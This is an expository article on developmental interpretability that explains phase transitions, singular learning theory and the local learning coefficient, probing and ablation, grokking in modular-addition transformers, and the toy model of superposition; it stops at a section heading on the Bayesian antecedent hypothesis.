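# Finding Phase Transitions and Internal Structure in Trained Neural Networks, and Scaling the Methods to Large Models

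## What phase transitions, singularities and probes are

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the function performs some task well, but nobody writes down the method that the trained network uses. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover that method. Some researchers study the trained network and try to infer what it computes from the numbers that pass through it. Others follow the network through training and look for phase transitions, which are short periods in which the network changes qualitatively. They hope that a structure is easiest to recognise as it forms. Both approaches have progressed furthest on networks small enough for a person to analyse completely. Commercial language models are vastly larger, and a method that gives correct results on a small network may not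 do so on a model of that size. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes the effect of scale on the formation of internal structure as under-explored.

### Training a transformer

Training usually begins from random weights. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on some data. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of examples and changes the weights slightly to lower the loss on that batch. A training run consists of many thousands of these steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in the run. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) analyzes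 all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights.

Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. If we picture the loss at each point as its height, we get the loss landscape, and training is a walk across it, mostly downhill.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the text, and this running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector on its own. These components read the residual stream and add their output to it, so the vector entering any layer is the sum of the token's starting vector and all the earlier outputs. A researcher can therefore remove a single component's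 output from the sum and see what changes. Pythia-1B has 16 layers with eight heads and one MLP each, which makes 144 components. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Physicists use the term "phase transition" for changes such as the freezing of water. In deep learning papers, it refers to at least three different things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

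In its loosest sense, a phase transition occurs when a score on some task stays flat over much of training and then climbs steeply. How steeply it climbs depends partly on the metric. If an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability 0.8, independently of the rest, the whole answer is right 11% of the time. Raising the probability per token to 0.95 makes the whole answer right 60% of the time. The share of perfect answers can therefore jump while the probability per token rises gradually. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the sudden abilities reported in language models were artefacts of such metrics. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics, in the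 losses on single examples and in internal representations. Conversely, the average loss over all text can fall smoothly even when individual skills appear abruptly, because they appear at different times.

A phase transition can also be a change of mechanism, in which components take on new roles or one circuit replaces another. The mechanism and the behaviour may change at different times and speeds. Barez and colleagues give the example of grokking, where a small network rather suddenly begins to answer unseen examples correctly, long after it has memorised its training examples. The circuit responsible grows gradually before then, while the score on unseen examples is still flat.

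The remaining meaning of "phase transition" comes from Bayesian statistics and describes a change that happens as the number of examples grows, not during a training run. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over all weight settings, the prior, and updates it with examples to get the posterior. After n examples, the posterior probability of a weight setting w is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−n·L(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on those examples, so the penalty for a poor fit grows with n. In the regular models of classical statistics, the posterior contracts steadily around one best setting. In a neural network, according to the theory, it can stay concentrated in one region of weight space as n grows and then, around some critical n, move to a quite different region, where the weights handle the task in another way. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in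 *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call this move a Bayesian phase transition. They use "dynamical transition" for a sudden drop between plateaus in the loss of an SGD run.

### Singular models and the local learning coefficient

Such jumps are possible because neural networks, unlike classical models, are singular. A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and any slight movement of the weights changes the predictions at a non-zero rate (formally, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere). Any other model is singular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe.

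Neural networks are singular. Many of them use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights leading into such a unit and halving the weights leading out leaves the network's function unchanged. In a 2024 interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet called such generic symmetries boring. The interesting freedom to change weights differs from one solution to another. For example, if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the function, which is not true of a unit that contributes to the output.

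Even a model with only two weights, a and b, can have a singularity. Suppose its output is a·b·x and the correct output is always zero. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is then perfect, and these settings form two lines that cross where both weights are zero. Elsewhere on the lines, the weights can move in only one direction without increasing the loss. At the crossing they can move in either of two directions, but moving in both at once increases the loss. Crossings like this are singularities, and singular learning theory, which Watanabe and his collaborators developed over about twenty years, is the branch of Bayesian statistics that can handle them.

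The theory's measure of freedom is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, written λ. Take a weight setting at the bottom of a dip in the loss landscape, draw a small ball around it, and ask what share of the settings in the ball have a loss within ε of the minimum. (The loss here is the average over everything the data source could produce, not just over the training examples.) As ε shrinks, this share V(ε) shrinks as well, and in the simplest case it does so as a power:

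V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent, λ, is the LLC. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, explain that allowing c times as much error multiplies the volume of acceptable weight settings by c^λ. Equivalently, once the weights are specified to within a small error, halving that error takes λ more bits.

A model with two weights, u and v, shows how the LLC behaves. If the loss is u² + v², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, which is proportional to ε¹, so the LLC is 1. If the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change it, so the settings within ε of the minimum form a strip along the line u = −v. The ball limits the strip's length, and its width is proportional to √ε. Its area is therefore proportional to ε^(1/2), and the LLC is 1/2, although the model still has two weights.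 Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's area by only about 10.

In some directions the loss does rise, but more slowly than a square. If the loss is u² + v⁴ and the tolerance ε is 0.0001, u can change by up to 0.01 and v by up to 0.1. As ε shrinks, the area within tolerance shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2) × ε^(1/4) = ε^(3/4), so the LLC is 3/4. A direction thus adds 1/2 to the LLC if the loss rises as a square, 1/4 if it rises as a fourth power, and nothing if the direction has no effect on the loss.

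This addition works only when the directions enter the loss as separate terms. For u²v⁴, an example that Lau and colleagues draw, the LLC is 1/4 and not 3/4. Along the line v = 0 the weight u is free and the loss rises as v⁴, so that a strip of width ε^(1/4) surrounds the line, and for small ε this strip outweighs the rest of the acceptable region. The crossing lines of the model above, with loss a²b², bring a further complication. Within the unit square the acceptable area is √ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The power is 1/2, but a logarithm comes with it. The full law makes room for this with a whole number m, the multiplicity, which is 2 here and 1 in the other examples:

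V(ε) ∝ ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

In a regular model with d weights, the loss near its minimum is a bowl-shaped sum of d squares in suitable coordinates, and λ is d/2, so counting parameters is a reasonable way to measure complexity. In a singular model, λ can be far below d/2 and depends on the data as well as the architecture, so the parameter count is no longer a reasonable measure. Murfet's rule of thumb is to count the squares and halve the number, so a model with ten variables has a λ of 5 if they all matter and 4 if only eight do.

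The LLC measures how the acceptable volume scales with the tolerance. Curvature affects only the constant in front, so a low LLC does not imply a shallow bowl. Multiplying u² + v² by 100, for example, makes the bowl much steeper and cuts the acceptable area to a hundredth at every tolerance, but the exponent stays at 1. The definition assumes that the weights are at a minimum, which a real network may not have reached in the middle of training. Nobody can compute these volumes directly in a space of millions of dimensions, so every published value for a large network is an estimate from random samples of nearby weights.

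The LLC explains why a posterior might jump. The probability of a region depends on how well its settings fit the data and how many of them there are. With few examples, a region with many settings but a mediocre loss can hold most of the probability. As the number of examples n grows, the penalty for the extra loss grows in proportion to n, while the advantage of having more settings grows only like log n (the free energy formula makes this tradeoff exact). At some point, most of the probability moves to a more accurate region with a higher LLC.

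All of this concerns the posterior, which covers every weight setting and changes with the number of examples, whereas an SGD run is a single point moving through the landscape. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this difficulty, noting that in physics an individual particle has no phase transitions in any meaningful sense. They still conjecture that most of what the deep learning literature calls phase transitions in training are also Bayesian phase transitions, because the same landscape shapes both processes. Chen and colleagues propose a similar idea, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that each dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian one.

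Both are conjectures. Murfet told Filan that going from the posterior to SGD was "not a theoretically justified step" in any rigorous sense, and that one has to check whether the prediction holds. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, named the same gap as one of two missing pieces in the theory. She noted that exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so no real training procedure carries it out. The other missing piece is an account of what distinguishes neural architectures from singular models in general. A shift in the LLC estimate between two checkpoints is therefore evidence about the landscape around them, but it does not by itself show that a posterior would have jumped.

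### Probes and ablations

The LLC describes a network's weights, while probes examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model tracks how many brackets are open in a line of code. She runs the model on many such lines, records the residual stream vector h at some layer, and fits a linear formula, w·h + b, to predict the known count. The model's weights stay fixed. If the formula also predicts well on lines not used in the fitting, the count is linearly decodable at that layer, and w gives the direction in which the activations vary with it.

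Whether the network uses the count is a separate question. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a probe can find a variable even when the task gives the network no reason to represent it. The networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some trained only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Others trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. In one design, a probe for tense was right 82.8% of the time on the past-tense network and 82.9% on the ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information had come from word vectors trained earlier on other text. When the same design started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61%, still above chance.

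An ablation tests more directly whether the network depends on a component. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the network performs. She can also ablate a probe's direction by subtracting only the part of the residual stream that lies along w.

Two studies did this with small transformers that process sequences of brackets, and got opposite results. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used languages with 20 to 40 types of bracket, in which the network must close the most recent open bracket with its matching partner. On the harder versions, nesting depth was decodable, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth, yet removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing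 position to the bracket that needed closing cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by 1.4. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, also removed a depth direction, and accuracy on whole sequences fell to nearly zero.

The tasks probably account for the difference. In a counter language, a running count is enough to determine which symbols may come next. With twenty types of bracket, the network has to track which type was opened last, and the depth does not contain that information. So the same variable, decoded the same way, can be essential in one network and nearly irrelevant in another, and the probe's score does not distinguish the two cases.

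Ablations also have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may have used information even if ablating it does no harm, because a second copy or another pathway can make up for the loss. For example, Sharma and colleagues' ablations showed that the depth and distance directions were not necessary, but further interventions indicated that their networks do use these directions to some extent in computing where attention goes. When an ablation does cause damage, the result is ambiguous, because erasing one variable can disturb others that share its directions.

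### The 2023 proposal

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* appeared in July 2023, after a meeting between researchers in singular learning theory and in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. It proposes to understand a network one phase transition at a time, much as developmental biology explains an organism by the steps through which it grows from an embryo. In its modest form, the programme has three tasks: detect when the network's internal structure changes during training, localise the change to a subset of the weights, and interpret it by working out how it fits with existing structures. According to the paper, this should show when and where to apply other safety tools. Ideally, developers could intervene in a training run, or abort it, when something like a tendency to deceive began to form.

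They were optimistic partly because earlier work on induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern) and on a small model of how networks pack many features into few dimensions had already found abrupt changes with an identifiable internal structure behind them. They also argued from physics, where transitions leave large, measurable traces and very different materials undergo the same few kinds of transition. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure, though not necessarily all of it, forms through transitions to make them a sensible way of organising the subject. They set aside six months to check this on known examples.

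The post lists ways the programme could fail. Transitions could be too rare, with a few large structures forming abruptly and nearly everything else accumulating gradually, with no transition to mark it. They could be too frequent, with some part of the weights almost always in transition and no good way to pick out the changes that matter. They could be too large, each involving most of the network, so that explaining one transition is as hard as explaining the whole network. Or they could be too isolated, so that researchers understand many structures separately but still can't combine them into a quantitative account of the finished network.

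Some of these conditions are harder to test than others. A study that starts from a known transition and finds its signature in the LLC provides very little evidence about whether transitions are too infrequent, because it doesn't cover what formed without one. Testing that requires a survey of a whole network. The existing evidence cited on "too large" includes a 2021 result by Li and colleagues that networks can reach excellent performance even when training is restricted to a very low-dimensional subspace of the weights. This is weaker support than it may seem, because a single direction in weight space can involve every weight in the network, so a low-dimensional change can still have no particular location.

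Outside researchers are interested in the programme but have reservations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) counts it among the attempts at a fundamental mechanics of learning, with different tools from the others. Kosoy doubted that phase transitions should be central, since singular learning theory might explain why networks generalise to new data whether or not they go through transitions. Murfet, an author of the proposal, told Filan that stage-like development was visible in transformers with about three million weights, but that its relevance to very large models remained unclear.

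The list also omits a possibility that is important for the safety use: researchers may be able to recognise a transition only in hindsight. According to Barez and colleagues, the evidence for the LLC still comes largely from researchers detecting a change after training has ended and matching it to an event they already know about, and nobody has yet predicted a transition before it occurred. A developer who wants to halt a run while a dangerous capability is forming has to recognise the transition without knowing beforehand what it will be.

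## Modular addition: reading an algorithm out of a small network

The best-understood transition in a neural network occurs in networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock. In addition modulo 12, 8 + 6 is 2, because the count returns to zero after 11. Addition modulo P works the same way with P numbers instead of 12. A network can memorise its training examples, or it can learn a procedure that also works on sums it has never seen. There are few enough sums that researchers can test a network on every pair they left out of training and see when it stops relying on memory.

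### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind and found that a network can start to generalise long after it has fit its training data. One network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered those examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it barely generalised to the other half before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to master it. The paper calls this delayed generalisation grokking. The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. When the task was combining permutations and 25–30% of the table was available for training, removing another 1% increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

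Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered such a network. Their main example, which adds modulo 113, is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, with a little over 200,000 weights. It reads a, b and an equals sign, and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. The training set was a random 30% of the 12,769 pairs, and each step used all of it, so one step is one epoch. They applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network had memorised its training sums by about epoch 1,400. Accuracy on the other 70% stayed low for roughly another 8,000 epochs and then rose to nearly 100%.

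### The algorithm

The trained network turns addition into rotation. The embedding, which converts each token into a vector, places the number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/P, and the whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the points wind around the circle as a runs from 0 to P − 1. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two inputs according to the school identities

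cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The products are the difficult part, since a transformer mostly adds things up. Attention can multiply, because the strength with which a head attends to a token multiplies whatever the head copies from it. In two of the four heads both factors are waves of the same frequency. Finally, the output weights score each candidate answer c by

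cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos w(a+b−c)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with k = 1, each unit corresponds to 30°. The 8 sits at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and the 6 sits at 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which is the point at 60°, or 2 on the dial. The candidate 2 scores 1, only slightly more than its neighbours 1 and 3, which score 0.87. Adding a second frequency, k = 5, widens the margin. The neighbours score −0.87 at that frequency, so they total 0, while the correct answer totals 2. The next-highest candidates, 0 and 4, total 1.

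The same thing happens modulo 113, where the network adds up five waves of different frequencies. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

### How the researchers established it

Nanda and colleagues started with Fourier transforms, which rewrite a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable size in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. This made the circular algorithm plausible. If the network used it, the output weights should read only ten quantities from the MLP, the cosine and the sine of w(a+b) at each of the five frequencies. Ten directions reproduced the matrix of output weights with an error below 0.55% of its size. Along each direction, the predicted wave explained 93–98% of the variance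 in the MLP's activity.

The researchers then tested the explanation by ablation. When they kept only the part of the MLP's output along these ten directions, the loss halved, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. When they removed that part and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made performance much worse, while removing all the other frequencies together cut the loss by 70%. The parts of the network's computation that the explanation leaves out were therefore making its performance slightly worse.

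The account is weakest inside the MLP, where the researchers fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs instead of deriving them from the weights. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. For the restricted loss, they kept only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies in the logits, then computed the loss. It is low if the circular algorithm alone can solve the task. For the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and computed the loss on the training examples. It is low if the network can answer those examples from memory. The two measures divide the run into three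 phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the long plateau, the network's answers on the training examples came to depend more and more on the circular algorithm, although its training loss hardly moved. The memorised solution was still there and added noise to the answers on unseen pairs. Deleting that noise by hand improved accuracy before the network's own accuracy had risen. The sudden jump in accuracy came when weight decay removed the memorised solution, after the circular algorithm had already formed.

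This explanation is after the fact, because both measures require the key frequencies, which the researchers took from the finished network. Four more runs from different random starting weights settled on three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between runs. All of them had memorised their examples by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Nanda and colleagues also tried a version that deletes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest effect. It works without knowing which frequencies will matter, but still requires knowing that the network computes with frequencies. They acknowledged that they could not predict when the transition would happen.

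Grokking also doesn't always require weight decay, as this one network might suggest. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation, but Power and colleagues had seen grokking without any in their division experiment. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that weight decay is unnecessary in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model's inputs contain one weak feature that always determines the answer and many irrelevant ones that happen to correlate with the answers in the training set. The model fits the irrelevant features quickly and learns the useful one slowly, which is enough to produce the delay. Too much weight decay can stop it from reaching the target accuracy. A plateau followed by a jump is therefore not enough to identify the process that caused it.

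### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the algorithm above the Clock and identified a second algorithm for the same task, the Pizza, in transformers whose attention is constant and so cannot multiply. These networks average the two points on the circle. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies at 210°, and the MLP doubles this angle to 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, or 2. The further apart the two points are, the closer their midpoint is to the centre. For opposite points, such as 8 and 2, the midpoint is the centre itself, so this frequency gives no answer. The Pizza's scores therefore depend on a − b, unlike the Clock's. When Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different widths and attention strengths, the learned algorithm changed sharply from one to the other. They called this a phase transition too, but it occurs across separately trained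 networks, not during training.

They confirmed the doubling by listing the MLP's outputs for every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this establishes what the MLP does but not how. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the two algorithms are versions of a single algorithm. In both, each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on one of the circles, and combining several circles singles out the right answer. The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and their transformers and MLPs of one to four layers fit this description. Whether two networks have learned "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. Predicting which pairs are hard for a network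 requires the more detailed description.

### The learning coefficient during grokking

Unlike restricted loss, which works for only one algorithm, the local learning coefficient (LLC) can be measured without knowing the algorithm. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the posterior gives more weight to the one with the lower LLC, so one might expect the LLC to fall during grokking.

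Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, compared networks that had learned addition modulo p with networks that had memorised a random table. The estimated LLC grew in proportion to p for addition and roughly as p² for memorising, as expected, since the number of entries to memorise grows as p². The estimates for addition were within a factor of two of the theoretical value. They also reported that estimates made during training followed the test loss. However, a commenter could not find the start of generalisation in the LLC curve and suspected that the curve only reflected the falling training loss.

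In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (December 2025) asked whether the theory could predict how long grokking takes. The idea came from chemistry, where reaction times depend exponentially on an energy. Lakkapragada used the change in free energy, which combines the loss with the LLC, between the memorising and the generalising network. Of 500 networks trained to add modulo 53, 168 grokked. The logarithm of their waiting time tended to fall as the change in free energy increased. Lakkapragada counted this as consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit explained little of the variation. The downward trend is also doubtful support, because the formula as printed implies an upward slope if its temperature constant is positive. In chemistry, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not the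 difference between them, and Lakkapragada leaves estimating that barrier to future work. A second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, was inconclusive because the slope changed sign with the method of detecting transitions.

Lakkapragada's LLC measurements were more successful where theory gives an exact value. For linear networks of limited rank r, with 100 inputs and outputs, the theoretical value is 100r − 0.5r², and the curve fitted to the measurements was close to 87r − 0.43r². For polynomials, the estimates fell below the theoretical value, probably because the estimator misses the coefficients of high powers, which hardly affect the output when the inputs are below 1. Lakkapragada instead attributes the shortfall to the narrow range of inputs, saying it lets different polynomials compute the same function, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. In a side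 experiment on sine waves, a large memorising network had a lower LLC than a compact generalising one, so a low LLC does not by itself identify the solution that generalises.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, separate which solution the posterior prefers from when training reaches it, and claim theoretical support only for the first. They followed 100 runs of a two-layer network adding modulo 53. The LLC, estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on unseen sums climbed. This is the best evidence so far that the LLC tracks grokking, though a standard measure of curvature peaked and fell at nearly the same time, and the two measures diverged only after the transition. Their formulas give weaker support. For a network with K hidden neurons and modulus p, the general LLC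 value for the late solution is K(3p − 1)/2, which is higher than the maximum of Kp/2 for the early, memorising solution. The late solution is guaranteed to be simpler by this measure only if it effectively uses fewer than about a third of its neurons. The paper's theory permits such a reduction but does not derive it.

### Number features in language models

Large language models also represent numbers with waves, usually with periods of 2, 5 and 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked these waves in a transformer with 300 million weights as it trained on about ten billion tokens of web text. They measured the strength of the waves in the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, and trained linear probes to read off a number's remainder after division, such as its last digit. Both measures rose smoothly throughout training, with no phase transition.

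Unlike the small networks, this model read its text only once, whereas grokking requires a limited set of examples seen many times. Nanda and colleagues found that training on fresh examples removes the delay between fitting and generalising. But on five-digit addition with fresh examples, the loss still fell in abrupt steps as the network learned each digit of the answer, so fresh data alone may not explain the smooth curves. Fu and colleagues also tracked only how the model represents numbers. A circuit that adds them could still form suddenly from features that had grown slowly.

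Fu and colleagues also warn that Fourier spectra alone can mislead. An LSTM, an older type of network, developed stronger waves of period 10 than the transformer when trained on the same text, yet probes on it did no better than chance. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the text shows the same periods. They list the modular addition work among the studies that inferred structure from such spectra. The objection applies to the first step of that work, but not to its ablations, which tested whether the network used the waves.

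Grokking did appear, but unreliably, in transformers of the same size trained only on sums of numbers up to 999, with about 500,000 examples repeated roughly a thousand times. With one standard training method, one of two runs grokked and the other never generalised.

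## A toy model where the transitions can be calculated

In the modular addition experiments, researchers could identify when a transition happened only afterwards. For one very small network, they can use theory to predict when a transition will happen, although the prediction is for the Bayesian posterior, not a training run. Chen and colleagues worked out the network's main solutions, the exact loss of each and, for three of them, the exact local learning coefficient (LLC). They then calculated how many examples it takes for the posterior to move from one solution to another, and compared these predictions with samples from the posterior and with the behaviour of gradient descent.

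### More features than dimensions

The network comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022). The paper uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activations. A layer with two dimensions has room for only two perpendicular directions. If it represents more than two features, their directions overlap, and each active feature also registers faintly as some of the others. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, which causes this interference. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because two of them are seldom active together and a ReLU can remove small amounts of interference.

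In one example from Elhage and colleagues, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were sparse, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues also noticed the loss falling in jumps during training, which they compared to energy levels in physics.

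Chen and colleagues studied the version with six features and two hidden dimensions. It is an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its own input after passing it through a narrower layer:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has six columns, one per feature, which we can draw as arrows in the plane. Including the six biases in b, the network has 18 parameters. Each input contains exactly one active feature, with a strength μ between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared error.

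When feature i is active, output j is ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ), so only the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them matter. Four arrows of length 1 at right angles, with zero biases, reproduce four features perfectly but lose the other two. Perpendicular arrows don't affect each other, and opposite arrows give a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero. A hexagon has arrows of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62. When one feature is fully on, its own output is 1.13, the outputs of its two neighbours are 0.25 instead of 0, and the other three outputs are 0. The hexagon makes a small error on every feature, but its total loss is lower than that of the four arrows.

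Chen and colleagues proved that these polygons are critical points, where the loss has zero slope in every direction and gradient descent slows down. In some variants, the network outputs zero for a feature without an arrow, and in others it outputs a constant 1/12, the feature's average value. A corner can also be dead, meaning its bias is so negative that its output never turns on.

| Solution | Features reproduced | Remaining features | Loss | LLC |
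|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with a dead corner | 3 | constant for two, zero for one | 0.153 | about 4.1 |
| Square | 4 | constant for one, zero for one | 0.104 | about 5.8 |
| Pentagon | 5 | zero | 0.069 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a constant | 5 | constant | 0.062 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 6 | none | 0.048 | 8.5 |

The last three LLCs are exact, and each is half the number of directions that affect the loss. Rotating the whole hexagon has no effect, so 17 of the 18 directions matter and the LLC is 17/2. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow (two numbers) and its bias (one number) can also change without effect as long as the bias stays negative enough. That leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7. When the network outputs the constant, all three numbers matter again and the LLC is 17/2. The values for the squares are estimates, because the loss is not smooth enough there for the usual theory to apply.

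### The free energy formula

The free energy of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of its share of the posterior, up to a constant that is the same for every region. The region with the lowest free energy is therefore the most probable. Watanabe's formula says that, to leading order in the number of examples n,

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is the LLC there.

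Both terms follow from the earlier definition of the LLC as a volume exponent. Each weight setting contributes its prior probability times exp(−nℓ) to the region's total, where ℓ is the setting's loss. Settings whose loss exceeds the region's minimum, L, by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, so the total is roughly exp(−nL) times the volume of settings within 1/n of the minimum. That volume shrinks like (1/n)^λ, so the negative logarithm of the product is nL + λ log n. The full formula also has a log log n term, which depends on the multiplicity, and terms that do not grow with n.

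Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 2, and another has a loss of 0.08 and an LLC of 10. The second solution's lower loss reduces its free energy by 0.02n relative to the first, but its higher LLC adds 8 log n. The two free energies are equal when 0.02n = 8 log n, which happens near n = 3,230. At n = 3,000 the odds are about 57 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution, and at n = 3,500 they are about 112 to 1 in favour of the more accurate one. The odds reverse over such a small change in n because probability depends exponentially on free energy.

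The formula is an approximation for large n, but a crossover happens at a particular n, where the neglected terms may still matter. Murfet told Filan in their 2024 interview that, about a year earlier, he and his collaborators had doubted whether the predicted jumps would appear even in toy systems.

### What the posterior does

Chen and colleagues predicted a crossover from pentagon to hexagon at n = 601. They tested this with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which, if run for long enough, samples each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. They ran it on ten datasets for each n and sorted the samples by number of corners. The pentagon was the most common solution just below n = 600, and the hexagon became the most common between 600 and 700.

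This is a good match, but it relies on more than the two leading terms, which alone would put the crossover near 445. The rest of the shift comes from a constant that Chen and colleagues took from the prior, which penalises large weights and therefore the hexagon's longer arrows. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constant terms are not well understood in general.

They advise against reading much into the comparison below n = 400, because the posterior is spread out and many samples resemble no known solution. The predictions also become sensitive to the LLC values in this range. Assuming that the LLCs of the pentagon and the square differ by 2, they calculate that the pentagon overtakes the square at about n = 380. With the estimated LLC of 5.8 for the square, the same equation gives about n = 240.

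Smaller versions of the network behaved as the theory predicts. With four features, the square has zero loss, and it dominated the posterior at every n. With five features, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon as n increased. A variant of the square with lower loss but a higher LLC than the square never dominated.

### What gradient descent does

Chen and colleagues trained the network on datasets of 1,000 examples. In one set of runs, they started it close to a square to make it more likely to pass through several solutions, and about a quarter of 30 such runs made a transition. In another set, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The runs settled on plateaus whose losses matched the catalogue of polygons, with sudden drops in between.

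The longest sequence Chen and colleagues found goes down the table, starting at the square with a dead corner, then moving to the square, the pentagon, and finally the pentagon with a constant. At each step the loss falls and the LLC rises, a pattern they call opposing staircases. They saw eight kinds of transition, and the estimated LLC rose in all of them. The estimates were rough. With a single fixed setting, the estimator gave negative values at some of the freest solutions, which an LLC cannot have, but it still ranked the solutions correctly.

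No run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. The posterior had switched to the hexagon well before n = 1,000, so with the same amount of data, gradient descent stayed at solutions that the posterior no longer favored. Chen and colleagues suggest that the move may be possible but very improbable at any one step, and they note that, in general, high barriers can separate two regions. A training run has to cross such a barrier, but the barrier doesn't affect the posterior, which depends only on how much low-loss volume each region contains.

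### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

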